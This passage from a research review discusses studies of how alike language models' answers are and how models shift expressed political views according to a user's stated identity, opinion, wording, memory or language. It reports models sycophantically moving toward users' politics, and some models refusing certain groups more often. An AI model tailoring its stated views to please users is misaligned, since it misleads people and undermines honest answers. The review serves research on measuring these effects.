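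Compared with 0.11, people's answers would look homogeneous too. The fairest comparison is between answers from different models and answers from different people, which gives a gap of 0.093. This gap appeared in all 13 languages except Basque. The larger gap of 0.200 compares one model's repeated answers with answers from several people. Davey and colleagues defend this comparison by arguing that many users consult the same model but hear from many different people. The two sets of answers still aren't equivalent, because nobody asked the same person 50 times.

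The models' answers were about four times as long as the human ones, which could have inflated their similarity. Davey and colleagues cut every answer to 500 characters and found nearly the same gap, both with another embedding model and with a simple measure of shared character sequences. But they ran these checks only on answers from the same model, so the gap of 0.093 between models and people was measured with only one embedding model and on full-length answers.

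The choice of measure can reverse a trend. Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, compared models released between 2024 and 2026. When they compared embeddings of whole answers, different models moved 10% closer together. When they used the same embedding model to match the answers sentence by sentence, the models moved 9.6% further apart. On most of the measures that changed significantly, each model became more repetitive while different models grew less alike.

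Human ratings favour the sentence-level result. Across 90 pairs of answers, people's ratings of similarity in meaning correlated at 0.606 with sentence matching and 0.417 with whole-answer embeddings. One pair scored 0.852 on embeddings but only 3 out of 5 on the human ratings. Qiu and colleagues also report a normalized score of 0.905 for embedding similarity between models, where 1 means that answers from two models are as alike as repeated answers from one. Its zero point is the similarity of randomly paired answers, mostly to different prompts, so Schaeffer and colleagues' objection applies to it. In the raw figures, answers from different models were 74% further apart than answers from the same model.

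Jiang and colleagues have shown that models repeat themselves, and to some extent each other, on open-ended requests. Schaeffer and colleagues have shown that the 0.8 threshold exaggerates how much the models repeat ideas, but they have not shown that the models' ideas are varied. The human comparison suggests that models resemble each other more than people do, though by a much smaller margin than the original reference implied.

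None of these studies recorded which side an answer took on a contested question. Essays for and against compulsory voting share a subject, much of their vocabulary and often a structure, so an embedding may place them close together. Researchers can test this by labelling a sample of answers by position, then comparing similarity scores between pairs that agree and pairs that disagree. If the two sets of scores overlap heavily, embedding distance can't measure views on that question.

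## Testing whether answers to one question vary

In the simplest test, researchers send a model the same question many times with no information about the user, so any differences among the answers are repeat variation. If the answers hardly differ, almost everyone who asks in those words gets the same view.

### Near-identical answers from GPT-3.5

Park, Schoenegger and Zhu (2023), in *Diminished Diversity-of-Thought in a Standard Large Language Model*, tested whether a language model could replace human participants in psychology experiments. They put the questions from 14 published studies to a version of GPT-3.5, about 1,000 times per study at a temperature of 1. In six of the studies, at least 99% of the runs gave the same answer to a question whose answers had to vary for the analysis to work. They called this the "correct answer" effect, because the model answered matters of judgement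 as uniformly as if they had a correct answer.

The human figures below come from Many Labs 2, a project that had repeated the same studies with thousands of people.

| Question | People | GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5, options reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is your political orientation? | 38% liberal, 39% moderate, 23% conservative | Over 99% conservative | Over 99% liberal |
| May you push a man in front of a trolley to save five people? | 17% yes | 0% yes | Under 1% yes |
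| A kiss from a favourite film star, or $50? | 51% kiss | 100% kiss | 100% kiss |
| A 1% chance of the kiss, or a 1% chance of the $50? | 47% kiss | 100% kiss | 54% kiss |

People's political orientations have an entropy of 1.55 bits, while GPT-3.5's have 0.06 bits or less whichever way the answer scale is ordered. The model picked whichever end of the scale came last, so pooling its answers from the two orders would produce about 1 bit of entropy that reflects only the change in order.

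Six of the nine near-unanimous answers held after the reversal, so order can't explain those. On the question about pushing the man, the answers stayed unanimous through 982 more runs in which persona prompts gave the model random combinations of age, race, religion and education. But the uniformity depended on the question. When the choice was to divert the trolley onto one person instead of pushing someone, the model called it permissible in 36% of runs.

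The result shows that near-zero variation on divisive questions is possible at an ordinary temperature. But GPT-3.5 is an old model and had to reply with a single letter, so the result doesn't show how common such low variation is in current models or in longer answers.

### Newer models on political questions

*Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) asked nine models directly about 24 political issues, then asked again in four other ways: after an opposing argument, after arguments for both sides, with the question in another form, and in other languages. In 118 of the 216 combinations of model and issue, the stance never changed. In the other 98, it changed under at least one of these variations, so repeating only the direct question would have made the model look more settled than it was. The paper took the majority verdict over several paraphrases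 as the stance, which leaves out any answers that went against the majority.

*Framing the Narrative* (2026) put each prompt to ten models five times and reported a "contradiction rate", the share of prompts whose answers fell on both sides of the neutral midpoint. The rate usefully ignores changes in how strongly answers favor one side, but it rises with the number of draws per prompt. A model that gives answers on the same side in 90% of its draws for each prompt would have a contradiction rate of 41% after five draws and 65% after ten, so rates from studies with different numbers of draws are not comparable.

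There is also evidence that different models lean the same way. *Clash of Languages* (2026) had 11 models write the case for and against various positions. A judge model found 14.5% of the pairs uneven, mostly on gender, immigration and climate change, and the unevenness ran in the same direction in all 11 models. The language of the prompt affected the models' neutral text about three times as much as the choice of model did.

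### Five models and 195 newspaper debates

*Argument Collapse* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2026) compares models with people writing about the same question, which none of those studies does. The human essays come from Room for Debate, a *New York Times* series in which several invited writers answered one question in short essays. Kim, Chang and colleagues used 195 debates and 1,039 essays, about five per debate, and left out questions whose answers change quickly with events. They gave GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro and MiniMax M2.7 only the debate question, and asked each model as many separate times as the debate had human writers.

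A judge model, Gemini 3 Flash, extracted the main argument of each essay and labeled whether each pair of arguments from the same debate substantially overlapped. On 100 test pairs, its labels matched those of each of two human raters 93% of the time. An argument counts as unique if it overlaps with no other argument from the same group (people or models).

A large group offers more chances of a match than a small one, so Kim and colleagues calculate the share that would be unique in a sample of fixed size:

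U = (1/N) Σ C(N − 1 − dᵢ, m − 1) / C(N − 1, m − 1)

Here N is the number of arguments in the group, dᵢ is the number that match argument i, m is the sample size and C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. If two of nine writers make the same argument, half of the samples of five that include the first writer will leave out the second, so each of their arguments counts as half unique.

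They repeated the analysis on longer replies from forums in the magazine *Boston Review*. They also compared the supporting arguments in essays that shared a main argument.

| Share of arguments that are unique | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Main arguments, *New York Times* (195 debates) | 65.3% | 3.4% |
| Main arguments, *Boston Review* (61 forums) | 78.6% | 18.4% |
| Main arguments, six most recent *Boston Review* forums | 84.0% | 35.6% |
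| Supporting arguments, *New York Times* (16 debates) | 41.0% | 9.1% |
| Supporting arguments, *Boston Review* (16 forums) | 42.2% | 16.3% |

One debate asked whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness. All five models argued for keeping basic hygiene but giving up on total sterility. Two of the nine human writers made the same argument. Others wrote that hygiene standards depend on culture, or that purification rituals are a search for the sacred. To support their arguments, people tended to cite a particular case, such as the flooding from Hurricane Sandy, while models more often cited unnamed research or general principles.

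The 3.4% measures agreement across models, not how often one model repeats itself. Kim and colleagues reduced each model's essays on a debate to one representative main argument and compared the five representatives. Agreement between representatives can differ widely from repetition within a model. For example, every model might make the same argument in 40% of its essays and never repeat itself in the rest. If the representative is a model's most frequent argument, all five representatives would match and the unique rate would be zero. Yet two essays, whether from the same model or different ones, would share that argument only 16% of the time.

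The human side has no such step, because each writer contributes only one essay. Comparing 65.3% with 3.4% may therefore exaggerate how much more alike the models are. Choosing one essay at random from each model would make the comparison closer. Scoring a single model's repeated essays would then show how much its answers vary. The figures for supporting arguments in the *Times* debates also seem to reflect agreement across models, since 80 essays over 16 debates come to five per debate.

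The choice of writers probably widens the gap further. An editor who invites five people to a debate wants five different arguments, so their essays are likely to vary more than essays by five ordinary readers would. Memorization is a less likely explanation, because the gap persisted in the six recent *Boston Review* forums, which appeared in 2025 and 2026, some of them after the models' training data ended. However, the models' rate on those forums was about ten times their rate on the *Times* debates, so 3.4% is not a fixed property of these models.

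Shares pooled across questions don't show how much answers to any one question vary, as the same study illustrates. On the 97 debates with two clear sides, 56.1% of the model essays supported the proposition, 34.5% opposed it and 9.4% did neither. The human shares were 49.7%, 43.1% and 7.2%. When the 97 debates are pooled, the models look very slightly more varied than people, with an entropy of 1.32 bits compared with 1.30.

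### Measuring repetition and agreement together

Two other studies measured both how often a model repeats itself and how often models agree, though on tasks that don't involve opinions. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) gave 105 models 96 requests for a one-word answer, such as "Name a tree", eight times each. Parikh compared the answers by exact matching, which avoids the embedding scores at issue in the Artificial Hivemind dispute. Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 1.2 different answers in eight tries and GPT-6.1 Sol averaged 1.7, while Microsoft's Phi-4 averaged about five.

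The models also gave the same answers as each other. Oak made up 95% of the trees they named, while only 31% of people said oak first. When models named a condiment other than ketchup, 91% of the answers were mustard. In 18 of the 20 categories with human data, the models' most common answer made up a larger share of responses than people's did. For 14 of the categories, Parikh also counted only each model's most frequent answer, which is similar to using one representative argument per model. The top answer then averaged 75% for models and 34% for people. Pooling all eight runs across all 20 categories gave similar averages of 69% and 36%, so reducing each model to one answer seems to distort the comparison only a little for single words. The human data came from American students around 2004, and a broader group would probably have varied more.

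*Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (Nakayashiki and Watanabe, 2026) compares which sentences people and models pick out as important. The human data are highlights that readers had made for their own purposes in 120 web documents. Nobody had recruited these readers for their differences. Eighteen models ranked the sentences of each document, and the top fifth of each ranking counted as that model's picks.

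On a typical document, each selection contains 14 of 70 sentences. Two readers share 4.1 of them, of which 3.5 are expected from the position and length of the sentences they chose. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5 share 8.7, of which 5.9 are expected. Dividing the excess by 14 puts every comparison on one scale:

| Comparison | Excess agreement |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 with itself on a second call | 0.272 |
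| GPT-5.4 with Claude Opus 5 | 0.203 |
| GPT-4o with itself on a second call | 0.101 |
| Median pair among the 18 models | 0.093 |
| Two readers | 0.040 |

Answers from GPT-5.4 and a rival company's model agreed twice as much as GPT-4o's answers agreed with each other. Agreement was also higher for newer models, at 0.178 for two from 2026 compared with 0.056 for two from 2024. Answers from the smallest models agreed with each other no more than readers' answers did.

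Part of the gap arose because models contributed their top picks, while readers who had marked too many sentences contributed a random subset. Using random subsets for the models too halved the gap between the GPT-5.4 and Claude pair and the readers, though it remained clearly above zero. Agreeing on which sentences are important also doesn't imply sharing a view, since people who disagree about compulsory voting might well highlight the same passage.

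### What people prefer and what models offer

A model's answers to everyday requests can also express values. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 of 60 ordinary chatbot requests and chose among four replies to each. Most sets of replies covered one of two dimensions from research on the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional and religious values to secular and rational ones, and the other from survival (economic and physical security) to self-expression. These sets included a reply at each end of the dimension, a balanced reply and a Llama model's default answer.

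People's average choices centred on the balanced reply but varied widely in every country. Twenty-one models wrote their own answers to the same requests, and a judge model scored the values in those answers. In English, nearly all the models' average scores fell on the secular and self-expression side. Only 41% of the human scores reached the lowest model scores on both dimensions.

The 41% is good evidence that the models lean one way, but weaker evidence that they vary less. Each point in the comparison is an average over requests, which smooths out variation within each request. If the requests divide evenly between the two dimensions, a person's score on one dimension averages about seven choices, and a model's score averages about 21 answers. The human averages would therefore be about 1.7 times as spread out even if people and models chose at random in the same way.

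Zhang and colleagues also drew four answers to the same request from a model at a temperature of 1. At least one answer expressed traditional values only 15% of the time, and at least one expressed survival values 30% of the time. If every answer had the same chance of expressing a given value, those rates would imply that about 4% of answers expressed traditional values and 8.5% expressed survival values. Raising the temperature from 0 to 0.5 to 1 did not steadily improve coverage.

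Zhang and colleagues argue that this uniformity also limits later training. Developers commonly sample a few answers to a prompt, ask people to pick the best and train the model on their choices. Suppose someone writes, "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would want a reply that draws on their faith, and others a secular one. If all the sampled replies are secular, a person who wanted a religious reply has to pick a secular one, and the data doesn't record what they would have preferred. Asking more people, or more varied people, doesn't help, because they would be choosing from the same secular replies.

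To test this, they took the prompts from the PRISM dataset and trained Llama models towards each end of the two dimensions. They changed only the source of the candidate answers, keeping the same training methods and the same judge to choose the preferred answers. When the candidates were independent draws from one model, or PRISM's original answers from 21 models, the fine-tuned models beat the untrained ones about as often as chance. The win rate rose to roughly 70–90% when a single model was instructed to represent diverse values and wrote all four candidates at once.

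They call this negatively correlated sampling, because including one kind of answer makes another of the same kind less likely. It raised the coverage of traditional values from 15% to 60% and of survival values from 30% to 53%. The judge model both stood in for people and graded the results, so the experiment shows that a model can learn a preference in training if the candidate answers reveal it, but not that real users would be better served.

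They then used the method to build Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. For the opening message of each conversation, a model wrote three candidate answers together, and the fourth was a default Llama answer. At least ten people judged the candidates for each of 2,582 prompts. These repeated judgments make the dataset useful for studying homogenization, because researchers can measure how far people disagree about answers to the same prompt.

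### Where variety disappears in training

Post-training usually has up to three stages. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on example answers. Preference optimization trains it on pairs of answers, one better than the other. Reinforcement learning then rewards it for answers that score well, for example by passing an automatic check.

*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* cites a 2024 study by Robert Kirk and colleagues, who found that training on human feedback reduced diversity both per input and across inputs. Per-input diversity is the variety among several answers to one prompt, which corresponds to within-question variation. Across-input diversity is the variety among answers to different prompts.

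In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras traced per-input diversity through the stages of Olmo 3, a family of open models. They drew 16 answers to each prompt from every version and measured the average embedding distance between them over 15 tasks. The Think version had learned from the worked reasoning of only two other models, and the Instruct version from a wider range of sources. The table gives changes as a percentage of the diversity before post-training.

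| Version | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference optimization | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |

The two versions reached similar levels of diversity in different ways. Variants that skipped the first two stages kept 93% of their diversity but were much less accurate. They answered 50–61% of a set of school mathematics problems correctly, compared with 93% for Think. Making Think answer without first writing out its reasoning did not restore its diversity.

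On the prompts from PRISM, Think lost 78% of its diversity, one of its largest losses, though this figure doesn't measure how many views it lost. When another model checked pairs of answers for contradictions, Think's answers to these prompts still contradicted each other more than they agreed, while Instruct's no longer did. The researchers couldn't tell whether Think was expressing opposing views or was incoherent.

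Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, argue that models acquire their favourite answers while learning to predict text, before the fine-tuning that reduces variety. They fine-tuned a Llama model on about 1,000 examples, including 30 metaphors, and then asked it for metaphors about time, doubt, hope, nostalgia and language, none of which had been subjects in the examples. Favourite comparisons still emerged for most of the five.

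The researchers then tried to change the model's favourite metaphors by adding one metaphor on each subject. If the added metaphor was already the favourite, its share rose to between 48% and 92%. When the example compared time to a sandwich, the model kept comparing time to a river. It took five to seven copies of an implausible metaphor for the model to adopt it. Even a Llama model with no post-training compared time to a river in 87% of its responses when the prompt began with a cheerful assistant's opening words. Without those words, its metaphors were far more varied.

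Parikh found a similar pattern in single words. Among the answers that other models often gave, models without post-training already ranked the most popular one first in 56–68% of categories, compared with 17% by chance. In one Olmo model, the entropy of the answers to a request fell from 3.19 bits to 1.35 after supervised fine-tuning and then only to 1.09. Part of that drop may come from the model learning to answer at all. In one case, though, fine-tuning created a new favourite rather than revealing an old one. When asked to pick any word, the same model never gave "serendipity" before fine-tuning, but gave it 14% of the time afterwards, more than any other word.

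For metaphors and single words, models often favour certain answers before post-training, and fine-tuning makes them give those answers far more consistently. This is less certain for contested questions, which Fortier and Parikh didn't test. Preference training could also add to the effect. Kim and colleagues tested two reward models, which score answers during training according to what people tend to prefer. When comparing human essays from the same debate, one model favoured common arguments over unique ones in 75% of debates, and the other did so in 67%.

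### Several views in one answer

Lake, Choi and Durrett (2025), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, object that much of the apparent loss of variety isn't real. They argue that post-training removes useless answers and combines the content of several short answers into one longer answer. Repeated draws then look alike because each covers the same range of views, so the model loses distributional pluralism but gains Overton pluralism.

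One test used 434 yes-or-no questions on disputed subjects, such as whether the gender wage gap is a myth. A Llama 2 model answered each question five times before post-training and five times after. Before post-training, its answers averaged 37 words and mostly said yes or no. Afterwards they averaged 412 words, presented both sides much more often, and varied less when the same question was repeated. On a separate set of open questions, most of the content that disappeared after post-training came from answers that GPT-4 had rated unhelpful.

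The newspaper debates partly test the objection that the models were gathering views rather than choosing among them. If they were, many of their essays should have taken no side. Only 9.4% took no side, compared with 7.2% of the human essays. The models did hedge more, taking a strong position in 63.4% of their essays, compared with 76.1% of the human essays. But writers are expected to take a position on a debate question, so the objection may still hold for questions that people ask in passing.

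Two results count against this objection. Nearly half of the models' supporting arguments fell into groups that came mostly from models, so the models were not simply collecting what people had said. And when Kim and colleagues asked each model for a set of deliberately different essays, a typical model still produced only about half of the main arguments that people had made. The 3.4% figure can't settle the matter, because the judge extracted only one main argument from each essay, however many others the essay mentioned. Repetition among supporting arguments can't settle it either, because essays that each covered the full range of reasons would also overlap.

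The two findings are compatible, because Lake and colleagues compared a model with its earlier version, while Kim and colleagues compared models with people. Post-training may discard little that was useful in the earlier version's answers, and those answers may already have been narrower than what people write. The claim that little useful is lost also depends on GPT-4's ratings. In the debate study, the judge models tended to prefer essays with common arguments. If GPT-4 has the same tendency, it would rate an unusual but reasonable view as unhelpful, and the loss of that view would be counted as the removal of unhelpful content. A more direct test would have people list the positions in every answer, then compare how many a single model answer covers with how many appear across repeated model answers and in human answers of the same length.

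## Testing whether the answer depends on who asks

Most of those tests gave the models only a question, whereas real users mention their politics, argue for a side or use the words their side prefers. To find out whether such cues change the answer, researchers have to vary them while keeping the question the same.

### The basic audit

Users influence a model's answer only if a different user would have got a different one, so counting how often the model agrees with people isn't enough to show this influence. In *Large Language Models are Echo Chambers*, Nehring, Gabryszak and colleagues (2024) gave five chatbots 333 opinions adapted from tweets on subjects such as abortion and atheism. The chatbots agreed about three times as often as they disagreed. But a chatbot that agrees with a supporter of legal abortion might also have defended legal abortion to an opponent.

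A basic audit on compulsory voting would use three inputs: the question alone, the question after the user has expressed support, and the question after the user has expressed opposition. Researchers would send each input perhaps 50 times and sort the answers by the view they express. After the correction for small samples, the differences in answers between the inputs are the between-user variation due to the user's stated opinion.

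Asking the question without describing the user shows which groups get a different answer because of who they are. Suppose supporters get a yes 90% of the time and opponents 50%. If anonymous users also get a yes 90% of the time, the answer changed only for opponents. If anonymous users get a yes 70% of the time, it changed for both groups.

### Identity

*Framing the Narrative* tested the effect of stated identities by putting a short biography of the user before questions from national election surveys in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia. The 2,700 biographies combined different political ideologies, races, genders, ages and levels of education. Eight models gave enough usable answers to analyse.

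Every one of these models shifted its answers towards the user's ideology. On a five-point scale, the gap between the answers to liberal and conservative users ranged from 0.61 points for Claude Haiku 5.5 to 1.48 for Qwen 3.6 27B. Ideology explained between 10% and 37% of the variance in a model's answers beyond what the other attributes explained. No other attribute explained more than 2%. Stating that a user was 70 or had a degree therefore hardly affected these models' answers, at least when the biography also gave the user's politics.

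A ninth model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, gave usable answers to only 59% of the biography prompts, and it failed to answer conservative users more often than liberal users. The researchers left it out of the comparison of views, but this difference in how often it answers is also a way of treating users differently.

### Stated opinions

*Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, from September 2026, treats refusals as a result in their own right. It covers 7,500 scripted conversations with six assistants on five topics, with 50 for each combination of assistant, topic and type of user. In the scripts on Catalan independence, abortion and climate change, the user held one of five positions, from strongly on one side to strongly on the other. Two judge models scored every answer that took a position.

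On Catalan independence, where 0 is strongly unionist and 10 strongly pro-independence, two assistants followed the user closely:

| User's position | DeepSeek V4 Flash | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly unionist | 1.74 | 2.80 |
| Moderately unionist | 2.04 | 3.09 |
| Undecided | 3.98 | 5.65 |
| Moderately pro-independence | 8.39 | 6.40 |
| Strongly pro-independence | 9.81 | 6.95 |

DeepSeek's five averages have a mean of 5.19, so a single score would make it look neutral. Their variance across the population depends on how common each kind of user is. It is 11.0 if all five kinds are equally common, but 5.1 if 60% of users are undecided, 15% hold each moderate position and 5% hold each strong one.

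DeepSeek also took a position more often after a conversation in which users described their views, doing so in 65–82% of its answers. When the conversation opened with the question, the rate was 26%, counting its replies when the user pressed twice for a straight answer. The rate for undecided users was within the 65–82% range, so having a conversation first may have mattered more than the user's politics. A neutral conversation of the same length would be a better baseline than the bare question.

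Whether the user pressed for a position also mattered. After the opening conversation, DeepSeek took a position in 19% of its first answers, but in 95% and 97% of its answers to the two follow-ups.

If a model refuses some users more selectively than others, it can appear to express different views to them. For example, a model that would otherwise give everyone the same mix of answers will look biased towards unionists if it refuses them whenever it would have disagreed with them. The audit tests for this using Lee bounds, which here assume that the model would answer a unionist whenever it would answer a supporter of independence. DeepSeek took a position in 71% of its answers to strong unionists and 68% of its answers to strong supporters of independence, so about 4% of the answers to unionists are extra. Removing either the 4% that most favour independence or the 4% that least favour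 it gives the limits of the possible gap between the two groups. These limits are 8.03 and 8.14 points, so selective answering can't explain the result.

The same test is inconclusive for Claude Opus 4.8 on abortion, because the bounds on the gap in its views run from −0.43 to 4.57 points, which includes zero. Claude clearly took a position more often with strongly conservative users, in 35% of its answers compared with 5% or less for every other group. Scoring its refusals at the midpoint would have hidden this difference, because it reduces the estimated shift in view per step of the user's position from 0.30 points to 0.02.

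Gemma 4 is the opposite case. When asked to place the Catalan users on the same scale, it gave a number every time, averaging 0 for strong unionists and 10 for strong supporters of independence. Yet it refused to give any of them its own position, so the cue was clear but did not change its response. Gemma could adapt to users, since it readily agreed with them on whether pineapple belongs on pizza.

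On the settled topics, all six assistants condemned Nazism even when the user sympathised with it, and four hardly changed their answers on climate change. Gemma took a position on climate change only about half the time when the user was a sceptic. Grok 4.3's agreement with the scientific consensus averaged 9.64 out of 10 when it had no information about the user, but 6.78 when the user was a strong sceptic.

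Scoring only the final answers can miss some of the adaptation. On abortion, DeepSeek took no position in about three-quarters of its answers to the direct question. But its earlier replies, given while users were still summarizing their own views, often favored the user's side. On a scale from 0 (abortion should always be illegal) to 10 (always legal), those replies averaged 2.92 for strong conservatives and 6.91 for strong liberals.

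### Separating identity from opinion

People who say they are conservative often state conservative opinions too, so researchers need to vary the two independently. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (Fu, Meng and colleagues, August 2026) did this with 13 models and 450 policy dilemmas. Each dilemma came with a short, neutral news item containing evidence for both sides. The researchers added a description of the user's political group, a first-person opinion, both or neither, then asked each model to comment on the news. Judge models scored the comments from −10 (left) to +10 (right).

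Both cues moved most models, but not the same models. Fu and colleagues measured the gap between a model's response to right-leaning and left-leaning versions of each cue:

| Model | Gap from identity | Gap from opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 15.8 | −5.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.6 | 10.3 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 4.0 | 8.3 |

Kimi's negative figure means it moved away from the stated opinion. Across all 13 models, the rankings on the two measures correlated at −0.76, so the models most affected by identity tended to be the least affected by opinion. Thirteen models are too few to establish the exact relationship, but Kimi would have wrongly appeared hard to influence in a test that used only stated opinions.

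When users revealed both, the average shift was 3.8–7.1 points, depending on the model. Adding the separate effects would have predicted 6.6–10.5 points. Single-cue estimates therefore can't be added up to predict the shift for a user who reveals several cues.

The large identity effects seem to conflict with the tiny effects of race, age and education in *Framing the Narrative*. The results probably differ because Fu and colleagues used political groups, such as "Committed Conservatives", and described each group's typical profile in terms that come close to stating an opinion. The opinion texts used only facts already in the news item, so new evidence can't explain their effect. The researchers ran the models at a temperature of 0 or the lowest available setting, so the study provides little evidence about how much answers vary across repeated runs.

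### Wording

Users also reveal their politics through their choice of words. *Framing the Narrative* wrote pairs of questions about the same policy with terms that opposing sides prefer, such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants". Ten models answered each version five times, both by multiple choice and in free text. The researchers counted how often the change of terms reversed the side a model took:

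| Models | Multiple choice | Free text | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven open-weight models | 24.0% | 9.8% | 16.9% |
| Three closed models | 7.3% | 1.2% | 4.2% |

Free-text answers are closer to normal use, and the figures for them are much lower, though for the open-weight models they range from 7.8% to 20.5% depending on which judge model scores the answers. The average for closed models also combines very different results. In multiple choice, GPT-6 Luna reversed in 20.9% of pairs, while Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite reversed in 0.9% or less.

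Some reversals could be chance, because a model may answer the same wording differently each time. But chance would shift answers in both directions, and all ten models shifted towards the side whose terms the question used, in both formats. It is less certain whether this shows that the models treat users differently. The paper acknowledges that paired terms don't always mean exactly the same thing, so a model may be answering a slightly different question rather than inferring who asked it.

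Building an assumption into the question had a larger effect. Among the open-weight models, it moved answers by an average of 1.22 points on the five-point scale, compared with 0.88 when only the terms changed. One version of a question on immigration might mention pressure on public services, and another the benefits for economic growth. These versions differ in content as well as vocabulary, so a change in the answer is weaker evidence that the model is adapting to the person.

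### When wording passes for identity

The problem is worse when researchers represent people by their writing style, because any rewrite that changes the style also changes many incidental details. *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, from November 2026, has a design that can separate the effect of style from the effect of those details. It studies decisions about complaints against financial companies, but the same design would work for opinions.

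Two language models each rewrote 1,000 complaints in 36 styles, with instructions to keep every fact. The styles suggested different combinations of age, place, education and social class. A third model, Jev, then estimated the probability of each remedy, including compensation. Because every style had two independent rewrites, the analysis could check whether an apparent effect of the writer's background appeared in both. The variation in Jev's probability of compensation for the same complaint broke down as follows:

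| Source | Share of variation within a complaint |
|---|---|
| Effects of the writer's background that appeared in both sets of rewrites | 1.6% |
| Overall differences between the two rewriting models | 47% |
| Effects of a style that appeared in only one set | 39% |
| Order of the options and chance | 12% |

With only one rewriting model, the first and third rows would have been impossible to tell apart. Together they make up about 41% of the variation, all of which would have looked like Jev treating people differently according to their background. Only about one twenty-fifth of that 41% appeared again in the second set. The rest probably comes mostly from incidental wording, although it could include real effects of background that only one rewriting model brought out.

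Individuals could get inconsistent decisions even though average differences between groups were small. Across Jev and two GPT models, switching between styles linked to different ages, classes or levels of education changed the rate of compensation by less than 0.5 percentage points. Yet two versions of the same complaint led to different compensation decisions 2.6–6.3% of the time. These changes went in both directions, so they largely cancelled out in the group averages.

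Some rewrites altered the facts. Two other models checked a sample and flagged material changes in 3.3% and 11.7% of rewrites. Among the rewrites that passed the check, decisions still disagreed at 92–94% of the original rate, so altered facts don't seem to be the main cause of the disagreement.

An opinion audit should express each cue about the user in several ways. For example, the user could say "I'm a trade unionist" in one version and mention a union meeting in another. If the answer changes with only one version, the cause may be the wording rather than the user's union membership.

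### Memory

Stored memory can carry a political cue into conversations where the user says nothing about politics. In *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025) tested this in ChatGPT running GPT-4o. They gave it four views typical of either Republican or Democratic voters, on guns, abortion, diversity programmes and vaccination. They supplied these views in two ways, through its memory and through its custom instructions, and then asked eight questions on other subjects in new chats. They also put the questions to an account with no stored views.

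Some of the differences matched the users' stored political views. When the researchers asked for three ways to improve America, ChatGPT recommended securing the border if the user had Republican custom instructions, and automatic voter registration and clean energy if the user had Democratic ones. None of the stored views were about these subjects.

The evidence that memory caused the differences is weak, however, because the researchers asked six of the eight questions only once for each set-up. They asked the other two, about recent news and science, on two days, and the news stories mostly changed even for the same user. The problem also shows in their word-overlap scores, which divide the number of distinct words that two answers share by the number that appear in either.

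| Answers compared | Average overlap |
|---|---|
| Republican and Democrat, both through memory | 0.24 |
| Republican and Democrat, both through custom instructions | 0.24 |
| Republican through memory and through custom instructions | 0.23 |
| Democrat through memory and through custom instructions | 0.30 |

The answers given to the two versions of the Republican user were no more alike than those given to a Republican and a Democrat. The scores give no clear evidence that memory has an effect, but they don't rule one out, because word overlap doesn't measure views.

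The stored Democratic and Republican memories also weren't matched. ChatGPT saved the Democratic views after some discussion, but for two of the Republican views it kept offering counterarguments until the researchers explicitly told it to remember them. Researchers could make the test stronger by writing matched memories, asking every question at least ten times per account, and having someone label the views without knowing which account received them.

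### Language

The language of a question is a clue to where the user may come from. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* translated questions about seven international disputes into the main language of each side. In 36.7% of cases, the side the model supported changed with the language. GPT-4o-mini, for example, supported Greece's claim to disputed Aegean islands when asked in Greek and Türkiye's when asked in Turkish.

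Each verdict was the majority of answers to three wordings, so chance could produce some reversals. A model that took the same side 90% of the time in both languages would appear to reverse in about 5% of cases, rising to 34% if it took that side only 70% of the time. In English, the models usually gave the same verdict for all three wordings of these disputes, so chance probably doesn't explain most of the reversals. Machine translation may have caused some reversals by changing the meaning.

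The paper suggests that a question in Turkish makes a model draw more on Turkish texts, which tend to favour Türkiye. If so, the model may be repeating what people usually write in that language without adjusting to the user. Either way, people on the two sides of a dispute get different views.

### Request, sycophancy or stereotype

A model's answer may change with the user because of a request, sycophancy or stereotyping, where the model guesses the user's opinion from a group they belong to. Researchers can separate these causes by changing what the user says before asking about compulsory voting. The examples below assume that the model expects trade unionists to support compulsory voting.

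| What the user says first | What a change in the answer suggests |
|---|---|
| Asks for the strongest case in favour | Requested adaptation |
| "I'm in favour" | Sycophancy, if the answer moves towards yes |
| "I'm a trade unionist" | Stereotyping, if the answer moves towards yes |
| "I'm a trade unionist, and I'm against it" | Sycophancy if it moves towards no, stereotyping if it moves towards yes |
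| Gives one argument for each side | General instability |

The fourth row is the most informative because the two explanations predict opposite results. Fu and colleagues included cases like this. When a user from the Committed Conservatives group argued for a left-leaning position, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120B moved about 7 points to the right, toward the group's usual politics rather than the user's stated position. Agreement between the judge models was weaker when both cues were present, so the direction of these shifts is more reliable than their size.

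The last row helps distinguish compliant models from unstable ones. In *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models*, models changed their original stance in 45 of 216 cases when given an argument against it, and in 37 when given arguments for both sides. Without Mistral 7B, the least stable model, the figures are 31 and 29. Much of the apparent compliance may therefore be instability that any extra text would reveal.

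Users can share information about themselves without asking a model to change the views it expresses. Someone who tells ChatGPT that they oppose gun control may want relevant examples but not want it to agree with them about immigration. Researchers should therefore score the view an answer expresses separately from its examples, tone and level of detail, which can reasonably vary between users.

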